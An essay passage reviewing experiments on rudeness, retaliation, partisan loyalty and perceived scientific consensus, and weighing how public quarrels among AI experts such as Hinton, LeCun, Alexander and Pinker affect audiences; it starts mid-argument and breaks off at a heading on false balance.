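An engineer who measures what AI models can do at a public testing laboratory, and who belongs to none of the camps, could gain as Vanni did only if the audience needed an expert. Galasso and colleagues made every participant pick a candidate, but a member of the public can respond to a quarrel about AI by ignoring all the experts, which is what Chinn's "wait and see" amounts to. A journalist on a deadline, or a senator who has to vote on a bill, is more like a voter and more likely to turn to the engineer.

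People would also have to know she exists. Participants saw Vanni's video alongside the other two, and the challenger who gained in Cava de' Tirreni already had more than a quarter of the vote. An AI researcher who stays out of a fight may get no coverage, especially if reporters use their limited space for the insults.

The audience would also have to see the engineer as an alternative to the quarrelling experts, not as one of them. Vanni was plainly a separate candidate, but someone who thinks of "AI experts" as a single group may trust the engineer less because of the quarrel. Someone who divides them all into doomers and boosters may assign her to a side as soon as she publishes a result. Her employer could help, since a laboratory that sells no AI and lobbies for no law gives people less reason to assign her to one.

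A bystander would have to stay out of the dispute as well as belong to neither of the two best-known camps. Margaret Mitchell belongs to neither, but her criticism of Hinton's silence at Google makes her a participant. Landi lost 12 points with a calm attack on a rival's record, so politeness might not have protected Mitchell. Galasso and colleagues did not test criticism aimed only at evidence. An expert who avoided even that kind of criticism would be of little use to anyone trying to find out who is right.

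Finally, the quarrel would have to put people off. Among the invented candidates, who had no parties or loyal supporters, Vanni gained 17 points. In the real election, where voters had loyalties and heard much besides the volunteers' message, the bystander gained about 4. Many people who follow the AI dispute already favour one camp and may enjoy seeing the other side insulted.

If these conditions hold, experts have less reason to attack each other, because an expert who damages a rival may send the rival's audience to someone else. Galasso and colleagues cite a study of American primaries in which candidates ran fewer negative advertisements when more challengers were in the race. News coverage that presents AI risk as a dispute between two camps removes this restraint, because attackers can then expect the people who leave a rival to come to them.

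## The view that tone matters little

On this view, an expert deciding whether to answer a rival should worry more about staying silent than about sounding rude, because people who hear a claim and no reply tend to believe it. If his arguments are good, he can lose his temper and still persuade people almost as well as if he had been polite.

### Four experiments on hostile arguments

The best evidence comes from Schmid and Werner, whose four experiments had 3,226 American participants. Each participant read an exchange in which a denier of well-established science spread misinformation. An advocate for science then replied, explaining what was misleading and adding facts, though some participants in the last three experiments saw no reply. The hostile comments made the same arguments as the neutral ones. The first three experiments concerned a vaccine against an invented disease, dysomeria,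 and the fourth concerned genetically modified food.

When a neutral denier got no reply, attitudes to the vaccine or the food fell by a *d* of just over 0.5 in all three experiments (here the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the changes). A reply, even a rude one, limited the damage. The table shows how much better each kind of reply did than silence in the third and fourth experiments, which had about 1,200 participants each.

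| Advantage over silence (*d*) | Neutral reply | Hostile reply |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the vaccine | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Attitude to modified food | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Intention to buy modified food | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The neutral and hostile replies did not differ significantly in any row. On a 100-point scale of attitudes to the vaccine, a neutral reply had a benefit of 7.0 points and a hostile one 5.5, so the rude advocate kept about four-fifths of the benefit. The share was similar for modified food (8.0 points out of 9.8).

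The two smaller experiments were less favourable to the rude advocate. In the first, hostility significantly weakened his rebuttal, by a *d* of about 0.2 for both attitudes and intentions. In the second, a hostile reply was more effective than silence on attitudes (*d* = 0.29), but its advantage on intentions (0.18) could be due to chance.

Schmid and Werner pooled the three experiments that compared hostile with neutral replies and estimated that hostility made the advocate's rebuttal less effective by 0.13 for attitudes and 0.08 for intentions. The difference for intentions passed their equivalence test, so it is trivially small if it exists. The difference for attitudes is probably real (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Hostility therefore seems to weaken a rebuttal slightly, but it does much less harm than not replying.

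A denier also lost little influence by being rude. Hostility reduced it by a pooled *d* of 0.12 for intentions and 0.06 for attitudes, and both results passed the equivalence test. People's dislike of rudeness therefore does little to protect them from a false claim.

Schmid and Werner hypothesized that expectancy violation would explain part of any loss from hostility, but the first experiment did not support this. Participants did not find hostile comments less expected than neutral ones, and how expected a reply seemed did not predict their attitudes. They suggest that people disapprove of hostility on social media but are not surprised by it. This may explain the conflict with Yuan's experiments, whose measure of expectancy violation partly captured disapproval.

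### Insults added to facts, and insults instead of facts

Milder insults gave a similar result. Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, showed 610 people a Twitter feed with a meme claiming that pasteurising milk kills its nutrients. Some participants also saw two users correct the meme in a neutral, sympathetic or rude way. One rude correction said that pasteurisation keeps people, "even idiots like you", from getting sick. All three kinds of correction reduced belief in the claim, with no significant difference between them. But with about 150 people per version, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2.

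The rude corrections did, however, make the original meme seem ruder than it did without any reply, although its wording was the same. If the same happens in expert disputes, an expert who stays courteous may still look rude because their opponent was rude.

In those experiments the rude speakers gave the same facts as the polite ones. Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, tested what happens when attacks replace the facts. They randomly assigned 470 German-speaking adults to five groups. One group watched a video about shining shoes. The other four watched an influencer argue for four minutes that science rests on lies, starting with the work of Robert Koch and Louis Pasteur on infectious diseases.

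Three of the four groups then read eight comments, four praising the video and four criticising it. The critical comments were personal attacks ("You have no idea what you're talking about") for one group, facts (such as that Koch's work lets doctors treat tuberculosis) for another, and two of each for the third. The fourth group saw no comments.

| Average rating out of 5 | Attacks | Facts | Two of each | No comments |
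|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the critical comments | 2.78 | 3.28 | 3.30 | |
| How informative the critical comments were | 2.40 | 2.85 | 2.80 | |
| Trustworthiness of the influencer | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| Trust in scientists | 3.78 | 3.85 | 3.81 | 3.78 |

Participants trusted comments that only attacked less than comments that only gave facts, but they trusted comments that did both as much as the purely factual ones. Perhaps the lack of any other content bothered them more than the insults did. No type of comment significantly changed trust in the influencer or in scientists, compared with the other types or with no comment.

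This last finding is only weak evidence against the claim that any answer is better than silence. Half the participants had a degree, and on average they rated their interest in science at 80 out of 100. They hardly trusted the influencer even when nobody had criticised him, so criticism could not lower their trust much. The four admiring comments may also have cancelled out some of the criticism.

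A reply may also need some substance to work. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, found that short corrections reduced belief in false claims only slightly, and often not significantly. The advocate in Schmid and Werner's study wrote two replies explaining what was wrong with the denier's claims. An AI expert who dismisses a claim without explaining why it is wrong may achieve little, even if he is polite.

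Some evidence suggests that tone matters more than this view implies. Torres Vera's *Do climate change communications need more f\*\*\*ing aggression?* describes two experiments by Shupei Yuan and Colin Kuehl on blog posts about climate change. The results were mixed, but aggressive posts tended to make readers less willing to act, for example by replacing their lawns with plants that need less water. Aggression could make readers more willing to act when it did not violate their expectations.

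The target of the aggression may explain some of the difference. One of Yuan and Kuehl's posts told the public to "Face the damning facts, people!" and asked readers to change their own behaviour, which could provoke reactance, whereas Schmid and Werner's participants saw someone else being insulted. But Yuan and Kuehl also tested posts aimed at politicians, and the target made no difference to readers' intentions, so this explanation is uncertain.

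### How credibility can fall while persuasion holds

Hostility lowered the perceived competence of the advocate's comments by a pooled *d* of 0.80 and that of the denier's comments by 0.95. These drops are at least six times as large as any pooled effect on attitudes or intentions.

A mediation analysis shows how a large loss can turn into a small one. In the third experiment, participants rated a hostile rebuttal about 23 points less competent than a neutral one on a 100-point scale. Each point of competence went with only 0.09 points of attitude to the vaccine. The expected loss of persuasion was therefore

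$$22.9 \times 0.09 \approx 2.1$$

points. People's attitudes depended mostly on other things, such as what they already thought of vaccines and what the advocate actually argued.

Schmid and Werner observed a still smaller loss of 1.5 points. The gap between the expected and observed losses was wider for intentions to buy modified food, which should have fallen by 3.6 points because of the advocate's loss of perceived competence but did not fall at all when he was hostile. They suggest that rudeness also has benefits that offset the harm. A blunt speaker may seem more authentic or dominant, his anger may show how outrageous he finds the other side's claim, and people may pay more attention.

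They did not measure any of these benefits. The analysis might instead overstate the harm, because people whom the advocate persuaded would probably rate his comments as more competent as a result.

The loss of credibility could still matter later. An expert who argues in public for years needs people to keep listening, and journalists and officials to keep asking for his opinion. He might win each argument while fewer people consult him. None of these experiments followed an audience long enough to find out, since participants read one exchange between strangers and answered at once.

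### Whether rudeness buys attention

Rudeness might increase an expert's total influence if it attracts a larger audience. If a hostile reply has four-fifths of a neutral reply's effect on each reader, it needs 25% more readers to have the same total effect.

Hostile posts attract attention. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid rude and disrespectful posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. That group spent about 9% less time on Facebook than the rest. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%.

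For public figures, most of the evidence comes from the American Congress. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) used software to score the incivility of 1.3 million tweets from 0 to 100. They estimated that a tweet scoring 100 got ten times as many retweets and eight times as many likes as one scoring 0. The average tweet scored between 10 and 25, however, so few politicians are choosing between those extremes.

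Motte (2025) gives a more useful estimate in *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media*. He compared tweets that the same politician posted in the same week, adjusting for how strongly each one criticised somebody and whether it used sarcasm or emotional appeals. Toxic tweets got about 17% more likes. If a rude expert's reply has 80% of a polite reply's effect on each reader, it needs 25% more readers to have the same total effect. If likes rise in step with readers, it would get only 17% more, and so achieve about 94% of what a polite reply would. This is a rough estimate because it combines Americans' views on vaccines and food with likes on politicians' tweets.

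The extra likes for toxic tweets went to politicians who were usually polite, not to those in the ruder half. By analogy, an insult from Yoshua Bengio would attract more attention than one from Yann LeCun. If expectancy violation matters, usually polite experts like Bengio would also lose more credibility by being rude.

Motte also found that voters' support for a politician rose by 2.4 percentage points in the week after an unusually toxic day, then returned to its earlier level. The rise came mostly from voters who shared the politician's ideology, while strong opponents became less likely to vote for him.

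But uncivil tweets can get attention without winning approval. Frimer and colleagues found that people outside Twitter thought worse of the tweets that got more likes. Their explanation is that uncivil tweets get so many retweets that they can collect more likes in total even if a smaller share of their readers like them. People retweeted uncivil tweets because they found them entertaining, not because they approved of them.

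The people who react to tweets are also unrepresentative of the public. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* compares reactions to 6,135 tweets by senators with the opinions of ordinary Americans. Tweets that dismissed opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets that engaged constructively with opponents, but the public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones. The users who react most often are a small minority who like dismissive posts. However, the majority admitted that they too would reward such posts more, even though they disapproved of them.

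Rudeness can even make people less interested in the speaker. Matthew Feinberg and Jeremy Frimer, who also studied Trump's and Biden's followers, ran an experiment in which 1,479 people read civil or uncivil statements by politicians, according to PsyPost. Feinberg writes in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the uncivil statements made people less interested in hearing more, even from politicians in their own party. In another experiment, people found a speech full of name-calling more attention-grabbing than a civil one but also more immoral, and the second effect outweighed the first.

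An AI expert who judges his posts by their likes could mistake curiosity for agreement. Frimer and colleagues found that politicians became more uncivil after their uncivil tweets had done especially well. Experts may respond the same way, although all this evidence concerns politicians. But in Chinn and Hart's experiment, conflict between scientists made readers pay less attention to a news story.

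### Why the result may not carry over to AI

Schmid and Werner's advocate had the scientific evidence on his side and could show where the denier was misleading people. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both recognised experts, and no body of evidence settles whether AI will cause human extinction. Answering an opponent helps the speaker whether or not he is right, so the benefits may cancel out if they answer each other.

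Seeming less competent could also do an advocate more harm in the AI dispute. People can judge some statements about vaccines by the facts in them, but a forecast about AI depends more on the forecaster's judgement. If each point of perceived competence moved attitudes by 0.3 points instead of 0.09, the rude advocate's loss of 23 points would make him about 7 points less persuasive. That is as much as a neutral reply gained over silence. The figure of 0.3 is invented, but the example shows that the case for ignoring tone depends on how much the audience needs to trust the speaker.

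The speakers' status differed too. The advocate appeared as an ordinary social media user, and Schmid and Werner point out that people may expect better manners from a doctor or a health official. The same is probably true of a Turing Award winner. The researchers also tested only written comments, and suspect that hostility would have larger effects on television, where viewers can see an angry face.

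Perhaps the most important difference is that the hostile advocate always gave his arguments in full. An expert can't control which of his words a journalist will quote, and people who saw only *Fortune*'s headline about LeCun and Dario Amodei got the insult without the argument, much like the participants in the trial by Till and colleagues who read only personal attacks.

The view is more plausible when a dispute is about something people can check, such as whether a lab's sandbox was secure or what a forecast predicted. An expert who sees a rival get such a fact wrong should probably correct it even if he can't do so politely, as long as he includes the evidence.

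If his rudeness discouraged other experts from speaking, however, it could cause the silence this view warns against. Schmid and Werner cite a survey in which scientists who had received more personal attacks during the pandemic said the experience had affected their readiness to speak in public. Anderson, Kelp and Choi (2026) are less worried in *Beyond incivility*. They surveyed 413 scientists at American universities and found that those who tend to keep quiet when others disagree were as willing as others to correct misinformation on social media. The best predictor of willingness was whether they thought correcting it would work. But their survey measured scientists' general habits and intentions, not how they behaved after someone had insulted them.

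## Who began it, and whose side the audience is on

The four views conflict partly because the experiments behind them used different audiences and began at different points in the quarrel. Yuan's readers read about a scientist who insulted people without provocation, whereas Schmid and Werner's advocate was responding to misinformation. In almost every case, the audience did not know the speaker. People who follow the AI dispute, by contrast, have often heard of the speaker, already favour one camp, and think the other camp was rude first.

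### Provocation

Retaliatory incivility is rudeness aimed back at the person who was rude first. Merrick Osborne and colleagues compared it with rudeness that starts a conflict in five preregistered experiments with 848 people in the United States. *Study finds retaliatory incivility is judged less harshly than instigatory incivility* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes the results.

In one experiment, 135 Reddit users named a forum that mattered to them and two people who often posted there. They then read an invented exchange between the two. The second person's reply was always rude, but the post it answered was rude in one version and ordinary in the other. Participants thought more highly of the replier when he had been provoked, and were about seven times as likely to upvote him.

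The researchers also asked 288 hockey and baseball fans to imagine a player on their own team who either started a physical confrontation or retaliated after an opponent did something similar. Fans thought the retaliating player was more admirable and more deserving of awards, even though he did not always retaliate against the original offender.

*2 Wrongs 1 Right Field Study Pilot Summaries*, an unsigned report of two pilot studies that apparently belong to the same project, suggests that the effect of retaliation depends on the setting. Fans rated how much the act changed their respect for the player, with zero meaning no change. Players who struck first lost respect in both sports (−0.67 in baseball and −0.42 in hockey). Respect for a baseball pitcher who retaliated barely changed (−0.01), but respect for a hockey player who retaliated rose (1.36). The pilots had only 84 and 73 participants,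 so these figures are rough. Hockey fans are used to fights, but people probably expect scientists to show at least as much restraint as baseball pitchers.

In one of two workplace experiments, 185 employees recalled or imagined a coworker who was rude first, was rude in return, or reacted to rudeness by taking it out on an uninvolved colleague. They were more lenient towards the coworker who was rude in return, but judged the one who took it out on an uninvolved colleague about as harshly as the one who was rude first.

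In the other, 240 people read emails in which one employee commented civilly or rudely on a colleague's report and another replied civilly, neutrally or rudely. The rating scales ran from negative to positive, so the researchers could tell that people did not admire a retaliator but only disliked him less. Participants rated him below the midpoint for both morality and respect, gave the civil reply the best ratings, and generally preferred even a neutral reply to a rude one.

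Osborne and colleagues had been more enthusiastic in their preprint, *Two Wrongs Is What Makes It More Right*. They also analysed 2.25 million Reddit comments there and called retaliation "a surprising path to social rewards". But Reddit upvotes, like the likes on senators' tweets, can rise even when most readers disapprove.

If these results carry over, an AI expert who answers an insult with an insult will get some leniency but would do better to answer politely. The leniency may also disappear if the reply targets people other than the one who insulted him. Employees did not excuse a coworker who turned on an uninvolved colleague, but sports fans did excuse a player who hit the offender's teammate. So if a rival calls a researcher deluded and the researcher replies that all "doomers" are fools, people who see the other camp as a team should consider the reply fair retaliation, while people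 who see it as separate individuals should consider it a new attack.

Participants in these experiments always knew what had come before the rude reply, but people who see an AI quarrel in a headline or a shared post often do not. If a journalist quotes only the reply, readers will probably think the person who wrote it started the fight.

### Supporters of a rude politician

Commentators often say that politicians who insult opponents are "throwing red meat" to their supporters. In *The Montagu Principle*, Frimer and Skitka (2018) tested whether supporters approve of such insults. The title refers to the eighteenth-century writer Mary Wortley Montagu, who wrote that civility "costs nothing and buys everything". They ran two observational studies and four experiments, with 4,837 participants in the experiments.

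For one observational study, they used software to measure the civility of more than 200 million words spoken in Congress. Frimer says in *Why Kindness Is a Winning Campaign Tactic*, an interview with Krebs, that the software counted things like titles ("Congresswoman") and tentative phrases ("I suggest"). Congress was more popular when its members spoke more civilly. According to Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?*, civility mattered about as much to Congress's approval ratings as crime and unemployment did.

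The other observational study compared Donald Trump's approval ratings during his first year as president with the number of insults he tweeted each day. Liberals and moderates approved of him less when he tweeted more insults, and conservatives' approval seemed to fall too, several days later. Trump may have insulted people more when he was already in trouble, but that can't explain the results of the randomised experiments.

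In one experiment, participants read either civil tweets by Trump or three or four of his most insulting ones. Everyone from his diehard opponents to his ordinary supporters approved of him less after reading the insults. The experiment detected no change in either direction among his diehard supporters, but it could easily have missed a small one because it had only about 1,000 participants. If one in ten was a diehard supporter (a hypothetical share), about 50 of them read each version, and the experiment would have detected a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about one time in six.

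Another experiment used real exchanges in which a journalist or commentator had attacked Trump first. His approval fell when participants read an insulting reply and rose when they read one in which he moved on to something else. Even diehard supporters preferred the civil reply. Frimer writes in Policy Options (2019) that it made no difference whether an opponent had insulted Trump first. This can be reconciled with Osborne and colleagues' results because the two teams made different comparisons. Osborne's participants judged a rude reply less harshly than an unprovoked insult, and Trump's supporters liked a rude reply less than a civil one. Osborne's email experiment found both patterns.

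The insults made Trump seem colder but had less effect on how dominant or honest he seemed. They also had little effect on the reputations of the people he insulted or on who participants thought had won the exchange. This supports the view that incivility harms the attacker, and it is evidence against the idea that an insult with no facts in it will discredit a well-known rival.

Politicians may keep insulting each other because, as Frimer suggests to Krebs, an insult can prove a person's loyalty to a group and help him join it. In the same way, a young AI researcher who mocks "boosters" might win friends among people who fear extinction, though the public would think no better of him.

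Party loyalty affects the standards people apply. Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats overwhelmingly want the other party's officials to treat their own side with respect, but are much less demanding about how their own officials treat the other side. That doesn't mean they enjoy the insults. According to *Americans hold their political leaders to a higher discursive standard* (2020), partisans expect better manners from their party's leaders than from its ordinary members. By analogy, people who fear AI might forgive an insult in an anonymous post that would embarrass them if it came from Geoffrey Hinton.

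### Supporters of a rude scientist

Studies of science are less consistent. In Yuan and Hang Lu's experiment on climate change, liberals reacted more negatively than conservatives to an aggressive blog post. This is surprising, because American liberals are on average more worried about the climate and so more likely to agree with the writer. Perhaps the liberals were embarrassed by an ally, or perhaps the conservatives had so little intention of changing their behaviour that the post could not reduce it much.

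*Call them COVIDiots*, by Haoran Chu, Shupei Yuan and Sixiao Liu, cites an experiment on genetically modified food that had the opposite result. People preferred an aggressive advocate to a polite one, but only if they already had a positive view of the food.

In an experiment in spring 2020, Chu, Yuan and Liu had 464 students at universities in Texas, Illinois and New York read a letter about the pandemic from a doctor who worked either locally or in another state. In the aggressive version, he complained of people's "stupidity and selfishness", while in the neutral one he asked everyone to follow instructions based on science.

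Aggression may have helped him slightly. After the analysis accounted for expectancy violation, students who read the aggressive letter rated their support for measures such as stay-at-home orders 0.20 points higher on a 5-point scale. Expectancy violation may have reduced support by 0.06 points, which would leave a net gain of about 0.14 points, or a *d* of roughly 0.15. The students already mostly agreed with him, with average support of 4.28 out of 5, so few of them can have felt that he was calling them stupid.

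The researchers also wanted to know whether people forgive a doctor more readily if they feel close to him. Being from out of state made the doctor seem less similar only to the least empathetic 37% of students, so the researchers looked at how similar to him each student felt. For each point of expectancy violation, students who felt one standard deviation more similar to him than average found him about 0.15 points less likable, while those who felt one standard deviation less similar found him 0.34 points less likable.

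Students who felt close to the doctor also seemed to take his tone as a sign that the situation was urgent. The more he violated their expectations, the more dangerous they thought the virus was, and the more they supported the measures. The steps of this path multiply:

$$0.77 \times 0.98 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$$

The aggressive letter raised expectancy violation by 0.77 points. Among students who felt close to the doctor, perceived danger rose 0.98 points with each point of violation, and support rose 0.05 points with each point of perceived danger. Multiplying these gives an increase in support of only about 0.04 points on a 5-point scale, compared with about 0.01 for students who felt distant. The evidence that closeness changes how people interpret an outburst is also weak, because the difference in perceived danger was not statistically significant and the study did not randomly assign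 students to feel close to the doctor. Students may have felt similar to him because they agreed with his letter.

If anger does signal urgency, it should help experts who warn about AI more than experts who reassure. A reader who feels close to Hinton might take his anger as a sign that he thinks the danger is near. Yann LeCun's anger could not signal danger in the same way, because his message is that there is little to fear. This inference is uncertain because the students could see the pandemic around them, while nobody can yet see an AI causing human extinction.

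### Scientists who take a political side

An expert can divide an audience without being rude. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose profiles included political posts modelled on real tweets. The table compares these academics with politically neutral ones.

| The scientist's posts | Credibility | Respondents' willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
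|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% lower | 42% lower |
| Moderately Republican | 9% lower | 8% lower |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% lower | 10.7% lower |

The main results held in a second sample of 2,000 people. Most of the loss came from the other party's supporters, and allies did not make up for it. Democrats found Democratic scientists about as credible as neutral ones. Republicans generally favoured moderately Republican scientists but had less confidence in strongly Republican ones.

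Journalists, who decide which experts the public hears from, reacted similarly. In a survey of 135, they rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to put their opinion pieces in a newsletter. For Democratic scientists, the drops were 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberals. Conservative journalists were as biased against Democratic scientists as liberal journalists were against Republican ones.

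In another task, Alabrese and colleagues found that economists could lose credibility with part of the audience just by posting research on a politically charged topic. If AI risk becomes a party issue, a researcher who politely posts a paper on it may lose the trust of one party's supporters. An insult would add to that loss. The experiment varied the posts' politics, not their civility, so it did not measure how much an insult would add, although the most strongly political posts may also have been the angriest.

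In the harassment experiment by Egelhofer and colleagues, people who resented academic elites lost the most trust in scientists who had been insulted. Such people may think less of any AI expert in a quarrel, whoever started it.

### From invented scientists to famous ones

Most of the evidence about scientists comes from studies of invented people such as Dr. Alex Johnson. Studies of real politicians give some idea of how well this evidence applies to famous experts, though politicians, unlike researchers, have voters and parties.

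Attacking others can damage even a famous person's reputation. Most groups thought less of Trump after reading his insults, although he was already extremely well known. In an interview with Grossmann (2025), *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*, the political scientist Mia Costa reaches a similar conclusion about politicians in general. She finds that divisive rhetoric brings them viral tweets, television appearances and donations, but that they do better in elections and in passing laws when they avoid attacking the other party.

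Strong opinions seem to provide more protection than fame does. Everyone had heard of Trump, but only his diehard supporters were unmoved by his insults.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same words. *More Than Just a Tweet* (Paravati, Gabriel and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 243 people and two surveys with 373 and 384. People whose politics were close to Trump's liked him more after reading his Twitter feed, apparently because they felt they knew him personally, while people with different politics liked him less. Frimer and Skitka's participants never liked him more for an insult, but the findings may be compatible. Paravati and colleagues tested his feed as a whole, and readers may have warmed to him for other reasons, despite the insults.

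Trump's insults also test expectancy violation theory. By May 2019 he had insulted 598 people, places and things on Twitter, according to Policy Options. Hardly anyone can have been surprised by another insult, yet insults still lowered his approval. People therefore penalise rudeness even when they expect it, and LeCun's reputation for bluntness may protect him less than the theory implies. It could still protect him somewhat, because the studies do not show whether Trump's hundredth insult lowered his approval as much as his first.

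Lewis (2025), in *Normalizing*, summarises research by Daniel Effron and William Brady on people who repeatedly hear about the same wrongdoing. Repetition dulls their emotional reaction, which can make them condemn the wrongdoing less, although the researchers argue that another mental process competes with this one. The finding concerns repeated reports of one offence, as when LeCun's "deluded" appears in several newspapers. People might react differently to a series of new insults.

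Insults probably do less harm to well-known targets. Trump's insults had little effect on his adversaries' reputations, whereas four anonymous comments noticeably lowered trust in two unknown scientists. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that fame explains the gap, but it is a plausible explanation, since readers knew nothing else about the scientists. If so, an insult would harm a junior AI researcher more than it would harm Hinton.

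Whether an AI expert counts as famous depends on who is listening. LeCun is famous among people who follow the dispute, but to much of the public he is probably as unfamiliar as Alex Johnson. Suppose that, of 100 people who read one of his insults, 80 have never heard of him and lower their rating by 0.5 points, 10 dislike him already and lower it by 0.2, and 10 are devoted supporters who do not change it. (All these numbers are invented.) The average loss is

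$$\frac{80 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 0.2 + 10 \times 0}{100} = 0.42$$

points. Among the 20 who knew him, it is only 0.1. Experiments with invented scientists would predict the reaction of the general public fairly well but exaggerate the reaction of people who already follow the dispute. An expert who gauges the damage from his own followers' replies would make the opposite mistake and underestimate it.

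### One insult and three readers

In October 2026 Scott Alexander called Steven Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", ten days after Pinker had politely declined to debate him. How people judge that insult should depend a lot on when they think the quarrel began.

In the two men's open letters, Pinker apologised for any offence and praised Alexander, who then attacked him. A neutral reader who sees only these letters will probably think that Alexander started the dispute, or at least that he answered courtesy with rudeness. Osborne's participants judged a rude answer more harshly when it followed a civil comment than when it followed a rude one, so this reader should think less of Alexander and perhaps better of Pinker, whose reply was civil.

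A supporter of Alexander would start the story earlier, with Pinker calling extinction scenarios preposterous and, by Alexander's account, passing on remarks that people who fear AI are paranoid. He would see the letter as retaliation and might take its anger as a sign of how much is at stake. But Frimer and Skitka's results suggest that he would not admire Alexander more for the insult and might have preferred a civil letter.

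A supporter of Pinker would say that he criticised only an idea. In her view, the quarrel began on 20 September, when Alexander took the criticism personally and challenged Pinker in public. She sees the insult as unprovoked, and it confirms what she already thought of "doomers". Her opinion of Alexander may not fall far, because it was already low.

These readers could reach different verdicts even if they all applied the same moral rule. Suppose each of them gives −1.5 to someone who starts a fight with an insult and −0.6 to someone who retaliates with one, and weighs the two by how likely it is that Alexander started it. (The ratings and probabilities are invented.)

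| Reader | Probability that Alexander started it | Rating of Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter of Alexander | 10% | −0.7 |
| Neutral reader | 70% | −1.2 |
| Supporter of Pinker | 90% | −1.4 |

The two supporters differ by 0.7 points only because they disagree about what happened. Favouritism would widen the gap. *I and My Friends are Good People* found that people excused rude behaviour when they imagined themselves or their friends doing it, but not when they imagined strangers doing it.

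The dates of the posts would not settle who began it, because readers also disagree about what counts as an insult. Vargiu and Garzia, in *Incivility Does Not Exist*, argue that no kind of speech is uncivil in itself and that incivility depends on perception and context. That goes too far for slurs and threats, but it describes "preposterous" well. Pinker's supporter hears the word as criticism of a story about paperclips, while someone who has spent years worrying about AI may take it personally.

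## How people judge expert agreement from a public quarrel

Someone who watches two AI experts quarrel forms an opinion of both, but may also estimate how many other experts accept each side's claims. Psychologists call this estimate perceived consensus. People who cannot check a claim often rely on how many experts accept it, and a public argument may be their only evidence of that.

### How much perceived consensus changes beliefs

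Most of the evidence concerns climate change. About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it, but many people guess a lower figure. A consensus message tells them the actual figure. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested this message on 10,527 people, whose average guess beforehand was about 85%. The table compares those who then read the 97% figure with a control group.

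| Outcome | Effect of the message (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believe, but it barely changed what people believed themselves. There was weak evidence that it had no effect on support for action. Two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found similar effects of 0.56 on perceived consensus and about 0.1 on beliefs and worry.

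The participants came from convenience samples and about two-thirds had a degree, so many of them had little to learn from the message. The message changed perceived consensus more among people who distrusted climate scientists or were on the political right, apparently because their initial estimates of the consensus were lower.

A third group also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This did not make them more worried or more supportive of action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people already knew roughly how many scientists thought so, or that 88% is too low to be convincing. If 88% is too low, consensus messages may be of little use in the dispute over AI risk, where prominent experts range from highly optimistic to highly pessimistic, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

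Supporters of consensus messages argue that perceived consensus is a "gateway belief", meaning that a higher estimate of expert agreement strengthens people's own beliefs and worry, which then increase their support for action. The legal scholar Dan Kahan objected in 2017 that the message in a leading experiment had not significantly changed the main beliefs in the model. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that it had, and that it increased support for action indirectly through those beliefs. The 27-country results partly support both sides, because the message did affect beliefs, but so little that any indirect effect on support for action must be very small.

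A larger change in perceived consensus might change belief more. In *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), 847 Americans imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, and rated their own belief in it at each level. On a 100-point scale, belief rose by an average of 0.24 points for each extra point of consensus. At that rate, correcting someone's guess from 85% to 97% would raise belief by about 3 points, and going from 50% to 90% would raise it by about 10. These figures may be too high, because everyone answered at all five levels and could see what the researchers were comparing.

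Participants also varied widely around this average. For about a quarter of them, belief tended to fall as consensus rose, and an increase in consensus from 97% to 99% lowered belief for 54% of participants. Orchinik and colleagues think this is because people also use the level of consensus to judge the scientists. As consensus rose, participants on average thought the scientists who accepted climate change were more skilled but also more biased. Near-unanimity could mean that experts have found the truth or that they are colluding.

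### Small amounts of dissent

Even a few dissenters may weaken support for a policy. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) told 1,000 Americans about different levels of scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Even modest dissent made people doubt the problem and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who had read nothing about the scientific debate.

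Aklin and Urpelainen conclude that people assume scientists agree almost completely unless they hear otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with the 27-country experiment, in which 72% of participants underestimated the consensus. Perhaps people assume agreement only on subjects where they have not heard experts argue, and they have heard experts argue about the climate for decades. Or perhaps the participants in Aklin and Urpelainen's study who read nothing made no assumption about scientists, and any mention of dissenters, however few, made the others think about reasons for doubt.

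The first quarrel about AI risk that someone sees might affect her more than the tenth. If she had assumed that AI experts broadly agreed on the need for regulation, learning that some do not could weaken her support for regulation. By the tenth quarrel, she would already know that experts disagree. This is an inference from environmental policy, and it would not apply to someone who never assumed that AI experts agreed.

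### False balance

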